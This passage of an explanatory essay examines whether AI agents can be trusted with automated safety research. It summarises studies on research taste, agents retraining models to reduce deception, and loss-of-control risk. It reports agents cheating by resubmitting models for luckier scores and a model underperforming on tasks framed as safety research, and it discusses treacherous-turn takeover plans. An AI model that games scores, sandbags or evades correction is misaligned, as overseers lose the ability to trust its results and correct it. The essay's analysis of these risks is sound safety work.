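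People also make this mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make it worse. Agents built on the same model are likely to make the same assumptions, and they can write papers faster than people can review them. Training also rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Some errors may be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent setting up a test for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested.

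Some evidence suggests that AI research looks better than it is. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models propose research in four fields, based on work published by 2025. Experts then compared a sample of the proposals with papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely the experts thought they were to succeed. A reviewer who judges research partly by its presentation would therefore rate AI's work too highly.

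*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise good safety research. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the test's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher had confidently rated one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and most other models were near the 50% expected from guessing.

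Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs that answered different research questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to focus on that.

A model can be good at other work and still lack this kind of judgement. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. But with only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be ten points too high or too low, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

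The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Before discussing the proposals, the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected for being clear. A commenter on *TASTE*'s LessWrong page calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The experts' low agreement is worrying in itself, because it suggests that people would also struggle to supervise AI's choices about what to research.

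### Where automated safety research works

AI agents do much better at safety research when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to retrain small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked its scores on several tests. Their top methods also reduced all ten behaviours on a further test that the agents never saw.

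They also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their results and the researchers couldn't. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck. Still, starting agents with a researcher's idea did not improve their results, which suggests the agents did not need much guidance on this kind of problem.

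In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The experiment went fairly well, and it is close to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which one model helps make its successor safe.

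But the experiment also shows how research can look right when it is wrong. When the agents worked towards one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The researchers knew this only because they had other tests to run. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to score, and that agents can't work on a failure nobody has yet learned to measure.

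Agents can therefore be good at reducing measured deception and poor at judging which research matters. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests. A developer impressed by the agents' scores might let them decide whether a new model is safe to release, though nobody has shown that they can do this reliably. Agents may also be worse at safety work for reasons their developers don't understand. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, cites an OpenAI test in which that model did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was strategic.

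The weakest step in the argument is the one from a mistaken safety assessment to a catastrophe. The mistake leads to catastrophe only if the approved model is dangerous, and the harm then comes from that model's misalignment. Bowkis and colleagues also say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often write out their intentions, but they doubt that methods that work now will work on much more capable models.

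### How an official report divides the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts reliability failures and loss of control under the same heading, malfunctions, but discusses them separately. Its examples of reliability failures include invented legal citations, misdiagnoses and financial losses. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, and others think it implausible. Loss of control would require systems that can undermine control, tend to use that capability harmfully, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity.

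Under this division, mistakes do limited harm and the worst outcomes require a harmful tendency. A catastrophe that began with an honest mistake has no obvious place in it. Correlated failures come up briefly under reliability, and people's excessive trust in automation comes up in a separate part on human autonomy.

They also identify three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control: how critical the systems it works with are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. These features matter just as much when an agent mistakes one database for another. They define reliability as functioning the way a developer or user intends, so a misaligned system is also unreliable by their definition.

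### Would a more reliable system be safer?

The best argument for treating the competence gap as a separate risk is that greater reliability reduces it, whereas greater reliability makes a system with bad goals more dangerous. Suppose one agent does 200 ordinary jobs, and another pursues a harmful plan that needs 200 steps to succeed. If errors are independent and any error ruins the plan, the same improvement has opposite effects:

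| Error rate per job or step | Honest agent makes at least one mistake | Harmful plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.996% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 87% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 98% |

The table also addresses the objection that an unreliable system is too incompetent to cause a catastrophe. The objection works well for takeover plans, which need many steps to go right, although an agent that could retry failed steps would do better than the table suggests. It is weaker for mistakes, because one wrong step can be enough if people have already put the system in charge of something critical.

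A reliable system with bad goals, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, may well be more dangerous than one that makes mistakes. It would keep causing harm on purpose and work around attempts to stop it, whereas a mistaken agent usually has no reason to resist correction. But the two problems are still different, because making an agent more reliable without checking its goals could reduce the risk from mistakes while increasing the risk from bad goals.

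The objection that this is ordinary engineering risk is harder to answer. Blackouts, false alarms and faulty updates happened without modern AI. Engineers have measures to prevent them, and Shah and colleagues expect those measures to work about as well on AI's mistakes.

The comparison with human error is weakest where those measures rely on one person catching what another has missed, as they often do. If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 jobs and an independent reviewer catches 90% of them, one in 10,000 gets through. If the reviewer is another AI model that shares most of the agent's misconceptions and catches only 10%, nine in 10,000 get through. Human reviewers also share biases, but a company can't easily solve the problem by using a different model as the reviewer, because the most capable models tend to make the same mistakes.

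Engineers have dealt with shared faults before by adding safeguards that work on a different principle. A language model's misconceptions don't affect a rule that blocks deletions or a backup that the agent can't reach. Such safeguards make the database problem look like ordinary engineering. They help much less with safety research, where nobody has a simple rule for recognising a wrong conclusion and no backup can undo the release of a dangerous model.
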